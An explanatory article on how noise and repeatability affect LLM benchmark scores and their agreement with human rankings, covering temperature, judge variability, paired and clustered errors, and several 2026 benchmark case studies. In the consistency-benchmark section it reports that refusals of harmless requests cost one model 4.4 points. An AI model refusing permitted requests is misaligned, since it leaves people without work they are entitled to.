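A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting changes the probabilities before the draw by raising each one to the power 1/temperature and rescaling them to add up to 1. If the only two possible tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1, these become 79% and 21% at temperature 0.3. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token.

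One different token early in an answer can lead to a different solution, so a model may solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. Evaluators could avoid most of this variation by setting the temperature to zero, but *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) notes that reasoning models usually need a higher temperature to reach their best accuracy.

Even at temperature zero, a model that runs on a provider's servers doesn't always give the same output, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* by the AI company Thinking Machines. Computers round the results of arithmetic on fractions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch can change how the hardware splits up its sums. Thinking Machines says the main cause of the varying output is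 that server load, and therefore batch size, changes unpredictably (quoted in Willison, 2025). The tiny differences in the totals can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and everything after that token may then differ too.

An LLM judge is also a language model, so its verdicts vary for the same reasons. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that lowering the judge's temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. *Reliability without Validity* cites earlier tests in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 and as few as 70% at temperature 1.

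Some benchmarks also generate new grading criteria for every run. LiveMCPBench tests agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with outside tools. According to *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), its default scorer uses a language model to list the key points that a solution to each task should cover, and a judge then grades the agent's work against that list. Because the list is new each time, the same work can be held to a stricter standard on the second run.

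Agents' tools and servers can also vary. A web search may return different pages, or a program may time out on a slow machine. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-percentage-point gap in Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores between the setups with the most and the fewest computing resources. Changing the setup on purpose tests reproducibility, not repeatability, but these resources can also change between runs if an evaluator doesn't control them.

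### How large the variation is

Vaghasiya and colleagues ran one agent, based on the model MiniMax-M2.7, 23 times on the 95 tasks in LiveMCPBench. Its scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, averaging 69.4% with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. With that much variation, two runs of the same agent would differ by more than 15 points about one time in twenty. A 10-point gap between single runs of two agents would therefore be weak evidence that the higher-scoring agent is better.

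This is more variation than luck on separate tasks would normally produce. If every task had the same 69.4% chance of success and the results were independent, the standard deviation would be 4.7 points. It would be lower if some tasks were easier than others, as they surely are. Something, such as a tool server outage, may therefore have affected many tasks in the same run, although with only 23 runs the excess could be chance. The researchers reran both the agent and the grading each time, so they can't say how much of the variation came from the judge.

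In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested five models three times on eight contests from Codeforces, a competitive programming website, and rated each model against the human contestants. MiniMax-M2's average rating was 1,832 on the first run, 1,503 on the second and 1,483 on the third, a range of 349 points. Kimi K2's average stayed within 29 points. The contests in the study's collection have only about seven problems each, so solving one more can change a model's rating substantially. In one very hard contest, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem on one run and none on another, and its two ratings were 1,348 points apart.

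The range between the highest and lowest score tends to grow with the number of runs. For scores that follow a bell curve, it averages about 1.7 standard deviations over three runs and 3.9 over 23. The standard deviation is therefore better for comparing studies.

Singh and Vempati (2026) found much steadier averages in *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2*. Their benchmark tests whether models can write correct input for particle physics software. Fixed rules grade the output, so only the models' answers vary. They ran ten models on 28 tasks, five times each. The standard deviation of a model's average score was typically 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. But 49 of the 280 combinations of model and task passed on some runs and failed on others.

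The average stayed steady partly because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. The score also includes partial credit, so a change from a near miss to a pass barely changes it. The number of tasks passed had a typical standard deviation of 0.94, or 3.4% of the 28 tasks, which is much closer to LiveMCPBench's 5.4 points.

The judge alone can make scores vary considerably between runs. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM judge in tests of database migration. At temperature zero, the judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items.

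Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four judges grade the same stored answers from ten models ten times, all at temperature zero and with no version changes. The table gives the chance that the verdict on a comparison differs between two runs.

| Judge | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
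| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

These rates differ about 40-fold within Arena-Hard-Auto, so a benchmark maker can't assume that one judge is as steady as another. The rate also depends on how changes are counted. Any two of Gemini's runs disagreed on 4.9% of the Arena-Hard-Auto comparisons, but over all ten runs its verdict changed at least once on 12.5% of them. A figure such as 16.2% is therefore hard to interpret without the number of repeats.

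Most of this noise averaged out in the rankings. With Gemini as the judge, the same models made up the top three and the top five on every run. With Sonnet 4.5, the top three on Arena-Hard-Auto differed in at least 51% of pairs of runs. Haiku almost never changed a verdict, but its top five still differed in at least 36% of pairs because two models were nearly tied for fifth place.

### Steady averages and unsteady items

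A developer who checks all the code a model writes may care most about its average success rate, but someone who lets a model process invoices unattended needs it to succeed every time. Two models with the same average can differ widely in how reliably they succeed on repeated runs. A model that solves only the same 90 of 100 items on every run gets 90% of the items right four times in a row, while a model with a 90% chance of solving each item on each run does so for only about 66% of them.

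In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models attempt 99 programming problems five times each. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on 54.1% of its attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 53.3%, but Sonnet solved 43.4% of the problems on all five attempts, compared with 36.4% for Gemini. Which of the two ranks higher therefore depends on whether the benchmark measures average success or consistency.

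*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built around consistency. It has 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts are grouped into 136 families, each with four versions of much the same task. Every model answered each prompt six times.

From the six answers, Kelly and colleagues estimate the chance that four attempts would all be correct. If c of the six are correct, it is the number of ways to choose four correct answers divided by the number of ways to choose any four:

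chance that all four are correct = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

An item with six correct answers out of six scores 1. With five, it scores 5/15, or 0.33, although its average is 0.83. The strictest score covers a whole family and requires 16 correct answers, four for each of the four prompts.

| Model | Single attempt | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
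| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

Sol had slightly more prompts than Astra that it solved at least once, but fewer that it solved every time. Both gaps are within the margin of error. Opus trails Astra by 6.6 points on a single attempt and by 29.4 points on the strictest score, where one failed answer out of 16 fails the whole family. Refusals of harmless requests account for 4.4 of those points.

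Across the 18 models tested, about half of the shortfall on the strictest score came from prompts that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half came from prompts that it got right on some attempts. A single run can't distinguish these two kinds of failure, which a developer would probably fix in different ways.

These results exaggerate how inconsistent models are on ordinary items, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that had made at least one model fail in testing. On Zhou and colleagues' programming problems, which they chose only for being recent, 79.7% of results were the same on all five attempts, and the figure for HEPToolBench was 82.5%.

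### Item noise and run noise

More runs can remove some of a score's uncertainty. If a model has probability p of solving a particular item on one run, its average result on that item over R runs varies around p with a variance of p(1 − p)/R.

The items also differ in difficulty, so p varies from item to item. If the benchmark's N items are a random sample of all the questions it could have asked, the choice of items adds a second source of chance. The two variances add up, and averaging over N items divides the total by N:

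variance of the score = (between-item variance + within-item variance / R) / N

The between-item variance is the variance of p across items, and the within-item variance is the average of p(1 − p). More runs reduce only the within-item part, while more items reduce both.

Suppose the between-item variance is 0.16 and the within-item variance is 0.05. They add up to 0.21, which for items marked right or wrong fits a model that succeeds on 70% of attempts (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21). The table shows the standard error, which is the square root of the score's variance. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the score.

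| Items | Runs | Standard error for all similar items | Standard error for these items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4.6 points | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 5 | 4.1 points | 1.0 point |
| 100 | Unlimited | 4.0 points | 0 |
| 200 | 1 | 3.2 points | 1.6 points |
| 500 | 1 | 2.0 points | 1.0 point |

Five runs of 100 items and one run of 500 items both take 500 answers. As an estimate of how the model does on this kind of task, the single run of 500 items has a standard error of 2.0 points, compared with 4.1 for the five runs of 100. More runs on the same 100 items could not bring the standard error below 4.0.

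For a fixed set of items, the between-item variance drops out and the standard error is √(within-item variance / NR). A repeatability test measures only the within-item variance. This standard error suits a developer checking whether a model's score on an internal test has really changed since last week, but a claim about mathematics or coding in general must also account for the between-item variance.

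Lowering the temperature doesn't get around the limit. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each item in one half of a benchmark and a 40% chance for each item in the other half. Its between-item variance is 0.01 and its within-item variance is 0.24. If, at temperature zero, it always solves the first half and never solves the second, the within-item variance falls to 0 but the between-item variance rises to 0.25, so the total is unchanged.

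At a temperature of zero, the score repeats perfectly, but one run predicts scores on other items no better than a run at the original temperature. Extra runs don't help either, because they all give the same score. On 100 items, five runs would give a standard error of 2.4 points at the original temperature and 5.0 points at zero. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against changing the temperature to reduce variance.

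### How much repetition helped on a coding benchmark

Zhou and colleagues estimated both variances for real models. They took the 100 most recent public problems on LeetCode, a website for programming practice, and submitted the models' code to the site's automatic checker. They dropped one problem because a model's provider returned no answers to it. With two versions of the prompt and five runs of each, they collected 15,840 results.

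For the median model, the within-item variance was 0.34 times the between-item variance, close to the ratio in the example above. By the formula, a second run would narrow that model's confidence interval by about 7%, five runs by 11%, and unlimited runs by 14%. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest possible reduction, at 23%.

Even after five runs, the intervals were too wide to separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking with 95% confidence. For example, GPT-4.1 scored 59.6% and GPT-4.1 mini 59.0%, and the estimated chance that GPT-4.1 is really ahead was only 57%.

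These percentages may not hold elsewhere. They come from a single coding benchmark at temperature 0.3, while many evaluators use 0.6 to 1.0, where within-item variance could be larger. Most problems were also either easy or very hard for a given model, so few results could change between runs. A benchmark with more items of middling difficulty would benefit more from repetition. The results also come from single answers that software checks, so they don't apply directly to agents or LLM judges.

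Judges seem to follow a similar pattern in Ayyagari's data, at least when the tested models' answers stay the same. With Gemini as the judge, one run of Arena-Hard-Auto could not separate six of the nine neighbouring pairs of models. A perfectly steady judge would also have left six undecided, because there were only 500 prompts. Across the seven combinations of judge and benchmark Ayyagari analysed, judge noise never added more than one undecided pair.

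### Repeated runs are not new items

Five runs of 99 problems give an evaluator 495 results for each model. The five results for each problem are far from independent, since a model that fails the first attempt will probably fail the rest. The usual formula for the standard error of a percentage assumes independent results, so it doesn't apply to all 495 pooled together.

For GPT-4.1, this pooled calculation gives a confidence interval 8.6 points wide. Zhou and colleagues show that the correct interval is 18.2 points wide for estimating how the model would do on new problems, but only 4.1 points wide for estimating how it does on these 99. For the median model, the pooled interval is about half as wide as it should be for new problems and twice as wide as it should be for these 99.

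*When LLMs get significantly worse* uses an extreme case to show how pooling repeated runs can create a false result. Suppose model X does better than model Y on 12 items, worse on 6, and ties on the rest. A standard test gives a p-value of 0.24, which is no evidence of a real difference. If the evaluator runs both models nine more times and gets the same answers, the extra runs add no information, but pooling them turns 12 against 6 into 120 against 60, and the p-value falls to about 0.00001.

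The remedy is a clustered standard error, which treats results that belong together as a group. If each group has m results and the correlation between results in the same group is ρ, the ordinary standard error is too small by a factor of about

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The median correlation for Zhou and colleagues' five runs was 0.74, which gives a correction factor of 2.0. An evaluator can get much the same correction with a bootstrap that resamples whole problems, together with all their runs.

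Different items can form clusters too, for example when a reading test asks several questions about one passage. In Humanity's First Exam, the four prompts in a family had correlations of 0.09 to 0.20 for the top 12 models, so ignoring the families would make the standard error about 11% to 21% too small. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, cites Miller for much larger effects, in which the clustered standard error is more than three times the ordinary one. Twenty questions per passage with a correlation of 0.45 would produce a ratio that large.

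Published standard errors often seem to be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% smaller than they should be.

### Comparing two models on the same items

Most people read a benchmark to compare models, and for that they need the uncertainty of the difference between two scores. If both models answered the same items, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, so much of the item noise cancels out. A paired comparison takes this into account by calculating the difference on each item first. With standard errors SE_X and SE_Y and a correlation r between the two models' item scores, the standard error of the difference is

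√(SE_X² + SE_Y² − 2r × SE_X × SE_Y)

Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals*, which summarises Miller's paper, explains that a higher correlation reduces this error. The formula without pairing omits the last term.

Suppose two models each have the variances from the earlier example, 0.16 between items and 0.05 within items, and their chances of solving each item have a correlation of 0.8. On 100 items, the standard error of the difference between their scores is as follows.

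| Method | One run | Five runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6.5 points | 5.8 points | 5.7 points |
| Paired | 4.0 points | 2.9 points | 2.5 points |

Pairing needs no extra runs, and here it reduces error more than any number of extra runs would without it. It also makes extra runs more useful. Five runs reduce the standard error of a single model's score by 10%, but they reduce the paired error by 28%, because item noise makes up less of the paired error. Zhou and colleagues' limit of 14% for the median model applies to the interval around one model's score, so it understates how much repetition can help when comparing two similar models. However, their comparisons of neighbouring models were already paired, and 12 of the 15 were still undecided.

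*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that a paired error applies to a pair of models, while a leaderboard usually shows one error bar per model. Two models' error bars can overlap even when a paired test clearly separates them. Miller therefore recommends that developers also publish the differences between models, the paired standard errors and the correlations between scores. A leaderboard with 20 models has 190 pairs, so its makers would do better to release the item-level results and let readers compare the pairs they care about.

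### Choosing the number of runs

To find out how well a score repeats, an evaluator can start with the standard deviation between runs. The table shows roughly how many runs are needed for the average score to fall within 2 points of its long-run value 95% of the time, calculated as (1.96 × standard deviation / 2)².

| Test | Standard deviation between runs | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| HEPToolBench, average score | 1.3 points | 2 |
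| Worked example with 100 items | 2.2 points | 5 |
| HEPToolBench, share of tasks passed | 3.4 points | 11 |
| LiveMCPBench | 5.4 points | 28 |

A blanket rule such as "run everything three times" would require more runs than the first of these needs and far fewer than the last needs. For LiveMCPBench, using the same grading criteria in every run might be a cheaper way to steady the score than doing 28 runs, although nobody has measured how much of the variation this would remove.

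Large benchmarks usually need fewer runs because each run already averages over many items. *When LLMs get significantly worse* reports that in autumn 2025 the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index used ten runs of AIME25, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, but only one run of MMLU-Pro, which has more than 12,000 questions. If the within-item variance is 0.05, the run-to-run standard error for 30 items is 4.1 points with one run and 1.3 points with ten. For 12,000 items, it is 0.2 points with one run.

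The ten runs make the AIME25 score repeatable, but it is still an imprecise measure of mathematical ability. If the between-item variance is 0.16, the standard error when generalizing the score to similar problems is still 7.4 points.

When the aim is to learn about a wider kind of task, an evaluator has to choose between more runs and more items. New items often cost far more than new answers, because someone has to write and check them. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs that makes the score most precise on a fixed budget:

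best number of runs = √[(within-item variance / between-item variance) × (cost of an item / cost of an answer)]

With variances of 0.05 and 0.16, one run is best if a new item costs about as much as three answers, and five are best if it costs as much as 80. The exact number of runs matters little. In Zhou and colleagues' data, five runs gave an interval only 1.3% wider than the best number of runs when items cost ten times what the researchers had assumed, and 9% wider when items cost a tenth of it.

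They recommend a pilot of two or three runs, mainly to estimate the two variances, which a single run can't separate. The estimate is rough. When they tried it on half of the problems and checked it against the other half, the estimated ratio of the variances was off by 0.18 to 0.27 on average, and the ratio is typically only about 0.34. For benchmarks with an LLM judge, Ayyagari recommends running the judge at least five times.

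All these formulas become unreliable on small benchmarks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that the usual error bars are inadequate with fewer than a few hundred items. If a model solves all 30 items on a test, for example, the standard formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail. The Wilson interval, an alternative for percentages, runs from 89% to 100%. Kelly and colleagues used the Wilson interval for the same reason, since most of their models solved at least one prompt in every family.

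More runs also cannot reveal a problem with conditions that stay the same in every run. Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *MARO*, compared their system for answering questions about Korean policy reports with a simpler one, using 100 questions and repeated runs. On a scale from 0 to 2, their system led on correctness by 0.060 when the judge could also see a record of the system's own checks. The 95% interval for that lead ran from −0.080 to 0.200, so the lead was uncertain. When the judge graded only the final answers, their system trailed by 0.010, and with a different language model writing the answers it trailed by 0.118. More runs under the first conditions could have narrowed the interval but would not have shown that the lead depended on what the judge could see.

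## How do the two checks limit each other?

If a benchmark's scores vary randomly between runs, its ranking can't closely match the voters' ranking, even if it measures exactly what they care about. But repeatability doesn't guarantee agreement, because a benchmark can produce the same wrong ranking on every run.

### How noise lowers a correlation

In 1904 Charles Spearman worked out how much noise lowers the correlation between two sets of scores:

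observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

The true correlation is the one an evaluator would find with unlimited runs and votes. Reliability here is a number from 0 to 1, the share of the variance in models' scores that comes from real differences between the models:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

Independent random errors make each set of scores more spread out but, on average, don't change how much the two sets rise and fall together. Correlation measures this shared movement relative to the spread, so the errors lower it.

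Suppose the true correlation between a benchmark and the human ranking is 0.95, and their reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.9. The expected correlation is then 0.95 × √(0.8 × 0.9), or about 0.81. Even a true correlation of 1 would give only about 0.85. The formula is exact for Pearson correlations. Noise also lowers Spearman and Kendall correlations, but not by exactly the same factor. With few models, the observed correlation can exceed this limit by chance.

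### Why similar models are harder

Reliability depends on the models as well as the test. In the table below, a benchmark's noise always has a standard deviation of 2 points, and only the spread of the models' true scores changes. The last column assumes a noise-free human ranking.

| Standard deviation of the models' true scores | Reliability | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.96 | 0.98 |
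| 5 points | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 2 points | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1 point | 0.20 | 0.45 |

A benchmark maker could truthfully report that scores repeat to within about 2 points in every row. That repeatability is good enough to rank models of very different strength, but half of the variation in scores between closely matched models would be noise.

In *GameCommBench*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) score AI commentary on chess, Go, football, basketball and an online game. When they repeated the evaluation three times for six models, the standard deviation of each of the six metrics was below 3.5% of its average. But the Spearman correlation between the rankings from different runs was only 0.856 for the least stable metric and 0.965 for the most stable. With six models, 0.856 corresponds to between two and three swaps of adjacent models.

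The correlation between two runs estimates a metric's reliability. For the least stable metric it was 0.856, so that metric could be expected to correlate at most √0.856, or about 0.93, with a perfect reference. Its actual agreement with human preference is unknown because people checked steps in the scoring, such as whether two descriptions referred to the same event, but did not say which commentary they preferred.

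Noise in the human ranking also limits how closely a benchmark can agree with it. The scores of the top ten models on Arena on November 22, 2026 had a variance of about 77, or a standard deviation of about 9 points. If each score had a standard error of 6 points, which is typical of about 3,000 votes per model, noise would account for 36 of the 77. The reliability of the scores would then be 0.53, and even a perfect benchmark would have an expected correlation of only 0.73 with them. With 12,000 votes per model, the standard error would halve to 3 points and the expected correlation would rise to about 0.91.

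### When to correct for noise

A researcher can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root in Spearman's formula. In the first example, this turns 0.81 back into 0.95. The correction is legitimate if the researcher wants to know whether the benchmark and the voters measure the same thing.

A developer who plans to run the benchmark once will get a score that includes its noise, so the 0.95 overstates how well that score will agree with human preferences. Correcting only for noise in the human ranking gives 0.81 / √0.9, or 0.85. *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (2026), which scores depression and anxiety from people's language, likewise corrects for the reliability of the clinical questionnaires but not of its own computed scores, to avoid inflated estimates.

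If the developer averages several runs, another standard formula gives the new reliability:

reliability of R runs = R × reliability of one run / [1 + (R − 1) × reliability of one run]

Averaging five runs raises the benchmark's repeatability from 0.8 to 0.95 and its expected correlation with the human ranking from 0.81 to 0.88. This assumes that all the noise varies between runs. Averaging would not remove noise from the choice of items.

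Correcting for noise can also give impossible results if the reliability estimate is too low. If the benchmark maker in the example estimated 0.5 instead of 0.8, the corrected correlation would be 1.2, above the maximum of 1. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, found this repeatedly when they compared two measures of how hard an image is for a model to learn. They calculated the correlation separately for 100 classes of about 500 images each, using averages over two training runs. After the standard correction, it was above 1 or below −1 in 70 classes, and the largest value was about 24,000.

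The cause is division by numbers close to zero. Li and Ni prove that the correction's expected squared error is infinite when both estimated reliabilities are positive, even if the correlation comes from separate training runs. They propose correcting only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper ends of their confidence intervals. In a simulation with 500 units, this more than halved the squared error compared with no correction. Benchmark validations often have only 10 to 40 models, so their reliability estimates are much less certain.

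The formula also assumes the errors in the two rankings are independent. The LLM judges that Frick and colleagues tested compared the same answers people had already voted on, so a model that happened to write unusually good answers would have gained in both rankings. This shared luck raises the observed correlation, and a correction for noise would raise it further. Li and Ni avoided a similar problem by taking their two measures from different training runs.

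Noise can't explain every low correlation. *SANEval* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, compared its scores with four people's ratings of 500 images. The raters agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.848 (1 means perfect agreement, and about 0 means agreement no better than chance). Yet the benchmark's correlation with the average rating was only 0.222 when the average was rounded and 0.104 when it was not. Alpha does not set an upper limit on this correlation, as *SANEval* notes, but disagreement among the raters is unlikely to explain a result this low.

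### Four combinations of agreement and repeatability

The table shows an invented benchmark for each combination.

| Agreement | Repeatability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | 2,000 varied items and a steady judge put 180 of 190 model pairs in the voters' order, and scores move by less than half a point between runs |
| High | Low | Scores vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, but the five models' true scores are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 |
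| Low | High | A program gives each answer one point per word |
| Low | Low | Scores vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the four models' true scores are 60, 61, 62 and 63 |

The benchmark with 2,000 items is the kind makers want, but some of its agreement with voters could still come from a shared bias, if both the judge and the voters favor confident or attractive answers.

The test of five very unequal models ranks them all correctly in about 99% of runs, although a single score can easily be 10 points off. Its high agreement with human preferences would mislead a developer who used the test to compare two versions of one model. If the versions' true scores differed by 2 points, a single run would put them in the wrong order about 39% of the time.

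The word-counting program is perfectly repeatable. Suppose model A answers in 60 words and is right 90% of the time, model B uses 150 words and is right 70% of the time, and model C uses 400 words and is right 40% of the time. Voters who care about correctness will rank the models A, B, C, but the program will rank them C, B, A on every run.

The test of four similar models puts only about 59% of pairs in the right order, so its agreement looks little better than guessing. But unlike the word counter, it measures the right thing. If all the noise varies between runs, averaging 100 runs would reduce the noise to half a point and raise the share of correctly ordered pairs to about 96%. A benchmark maker who finds low agreement should therefore check repeatability before replacing the judge or the items.

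### Biases that repeat

Real judges can be both highly repeatable and strongly biased. *Reliability without Validity* had 16 judges repeat their verdicts on MT-Bench. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992. But when the judges saw every pair of answers in both orders, Qwen chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a judge without position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and chose one position about 62% of the time. The paper recommends checking for position bias whenever test–retest reliability is above 0.95.

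A benchmark maker can cancel much of this bias by showing each pair in both orders. Length bias is harder to cancel because the longer answer is longer in either position. The same paper found almost no link between length and verdicts in any of its 21 judges, so the word counter exaggerates the length bias of current judges. However, the paper used only one set of judging instructions, and it warns against assuming that length bias has disappeared.

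A judge can also ignore every irrelevant feature and still miss relevant ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a judge's steadiness under irrelevant edits puts no limit on its sensitivity to relevant ones. For example, a judge that always gives the same verdict is perfectly steady but never responds to a relevant edit.

They then tested seven judges on edited scientific claims, and people decided which edits made a claim go beyond its evidence. At comparable settings, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed the verdict.

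Chen, Chen and colleagues also show that fixed rules based only on surface features, such as length and formatting, reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. Such rules give the same verdict every time, so a benchmark maker could report respectable agreement and repeatability for a scorer that ignores the content of the answers.

### Fixed seeds, stored answers and temperature zero

Evaluators can make repeated scores match more closely by setting the temperature to zero, fixing the seed or caching answers. A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, and the same seed produces the same sequence of random choices. A cache stores a model's first reply and returns it whenever the same request is repeated.

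All three can hide an error without removing it. Suppose model X's true score is 70% and model Y's is 71%, but with one particular seed X scores 73% and Y scores 69%. Every run with that seed will wrongly put X ahead by 4 points, and the standard deviation between runs will be zero. An evaluator who used several different seeds would have seen X lead in some runs and Y in others.

Identical runs of a benchmark have the same expected agreement with human preferences as any other single run. But an evaluator who calculates reliability from them will get 1, and Spearman's formula will then make it look as if noise in the benchmark has not lowered that agreement.

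Fixed seeds and stored answers still help find software faults and let other people check a published number, but they don't measure how much another run would differ. *Reliability without Validity* turned caching off for this reason and recommends at least three independent runs. It also recommends temperature zero, which suits a judge that will always run at that setting.

Rerunning only part of a benchmark can mislead in the same way. *TextEditBench* (2025), which tests how well models edit text in images, had GPT-4o score the same images three times. The scores rarely differed by more than 0.3 percentage points, and the paper concludes that its results are "both reproducible and equitable". The repeated scoring shows that GPT-4o was consistent on those images, but it doesn't show whether the scores were fair or how much they would change if the models made new images.

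### SlopBench and its own voting arena

*SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) ranks 18 models by how much "AI slop" they write, meaning stiff and repetitive prose. Each model wrote up to ten answers to each of 112 tasks, which covered emails, essays, social posts and workplace messages, for a total of 19,928 answers. A program then checked for answers that exceeded the requested length, repeated opening words, paragraphs of uniform length, and stock phrases. Mistral Large had the worst overall score, at 40.6, and Kimi K2.6 had the best, at 21.1.

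Running the program again on the saved answers reproduces every score exactly. This confirms that the software works as published, but the answers are the main source of noise. Roongta and colleagues collected repeated answers within one run but did not repeat the whole run. They also did not keep a full record of dates, seeds and temperature settings, so no one else can repeat it under the same conditions. They could have roughly tested repeatability by splitting the ten answers per task into two groups and scoring each group.

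There is some reason to expect different results from a second run. Three of DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1,120 answers ran to more than 2,000 words when the task asked for 25 to 70. These answers, which might not recur, helped give the model the worst length score of all, 19.2. Capping the penalty for each answer would have reduced that score to 8.3.

Roongta and colleagues instead used a bootstrap that resampled the tasks. Only Mistral Large kept a single rank across the 95% interval, while DeepSeek's rank ranged from 8th to 18th. The ranking also depended on how the four measures were weighted, and none of 500 random sets of weights reproduced it in full.

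To check agreement with people, they set up a website where visitors saw two anonymous answers and chose the sloppier one or marked both. The site's counter shows 1,587 votes, but the ratings for these 18 models rest on 2,914 model-games, equivalent to about 1,457 votes because each vote counts as a game for both models. The vote log is unpublished, and Roongta and colleagues could not fully explain the difference.

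The correlation between the slop scores and the visitors' ratings was −0.115, with a 95% interval from −0.55 to 0.37. A good slop score should correlate strongly and negatively with the ratings, because a higher rating means that visitors found a model's writing cleaner. The interval is compatible with moderate agreement, no agreement or moderate disagreement.

Noise in the votes makes the correlation of −0.115 even less informative. Roongta and colleagues simulated an arena in which all 18 models were equally sloppy. Luck alone typically produced a gap of about 170 points between the highest and lowest ratings, and the real gap was 209. These figures put the reliability of the ratings at roughly 1 − (170/209)², or 0.34, so even a perfect slop score would have an expected correlation of only about −0.58 with them. The reliability could also be zero, because luck can produce a gap of 209.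 Correcting the −0.115 for noise would therefore be unsafe.

Roongta and colleagues concede that more votes would not help under the current rating system. The website uses Elo with K fixed at 32, so new battles keep moving the ratings no matter how many came before. In their simulation, 30 times as many votes left the gap due to luck almost unchanged. Switching to a Bradley-Terry model would give a standard error of about 27 points with the present votes and 16 points with 4,500 evenly distributed ones. Narrowing the interval around the correlation to roughly ±0.3 would also require about 46 models.

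They also acknowledge that they chose the weights themselves and can't show that they did so before seeing the results. They disclose that they work for Slashy, which sells an AI email program and chooses among such models for it. The visitors' votes therefore don't support the ranking, though they hardly count against it.

### GenArena, a benchmark for image editing

*GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports stronger results on both checks. Its benchmark has 6,086 prompts for editing or combining images. A judge that can read images compares two models' results in both orders, and a Bradley-Terry model turns its verdicts into a ranking.

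The main agreement figure is a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with Arena for the method that compares images directly, against 0.36 for the usual method of scoring each image separately. Across the same seven models, the comparison method put 18 of the 21 pairs in the voters' order, and separate scoring put 12. But the two methods also used different judges, and some of the separate scores came from other papers, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from comparing images directly.

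To measure repeatability, Li, Qu and colleagues ran a judge five times on the same images. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.66 and 0.86 for direct comparisons, depending on the dataset, and between 0.52 and 0.73 for separate scores. If the judge chose each side about equally often and declared no ties, an alpha of 0.66 would mean that two runs disagreed on about 17% of comparisons. Much of that noise should average out over thousands of prompts, but they didn't repeat the full ranking to test this, and they didn't generate new images. They tested the 8-billion-parameter version of the judge, while the published ranking uses the 32-billion-parameter version.

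The published ranking's three parts differ in how well they agree with Arena. The last column below shows the correlation recalculated from the published ranks without one model, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.

| Task | Models | Spearman with Arena | Without GPT Image 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic editing | 11 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Editing that requires reasoning | 11 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Combining several images | 9 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

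Dropping a model after seeing the results shows where much of the disagreement comes from, but it doesn't make the agreement figure fairer. Arena's voters ranked GPT Image 1 ninth of the 11 models, while the judge ranked it fifth for basic editing and third for reasoning. Random noise in the judge's scores would be unlikely to raise the same model's rank in all three parts. Noise in the votes is also an unlikely explanation, because Arena's score for GPT Image 1 was 95 points below that of Flux.2 [dev], which the judge ranked below GPT Image 1 in every part.

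The judge's preferences may differ from the voters', or GPT Image 1 may do better on GenArena's prompts than on Arena's. Li, Qu and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation for the 0.50, since Arena's prompts are simpler than their own image-combining tasks. Settling the question would require people to vote on images made from GenArena's prompts, because more runs of the judge couldn't do it.
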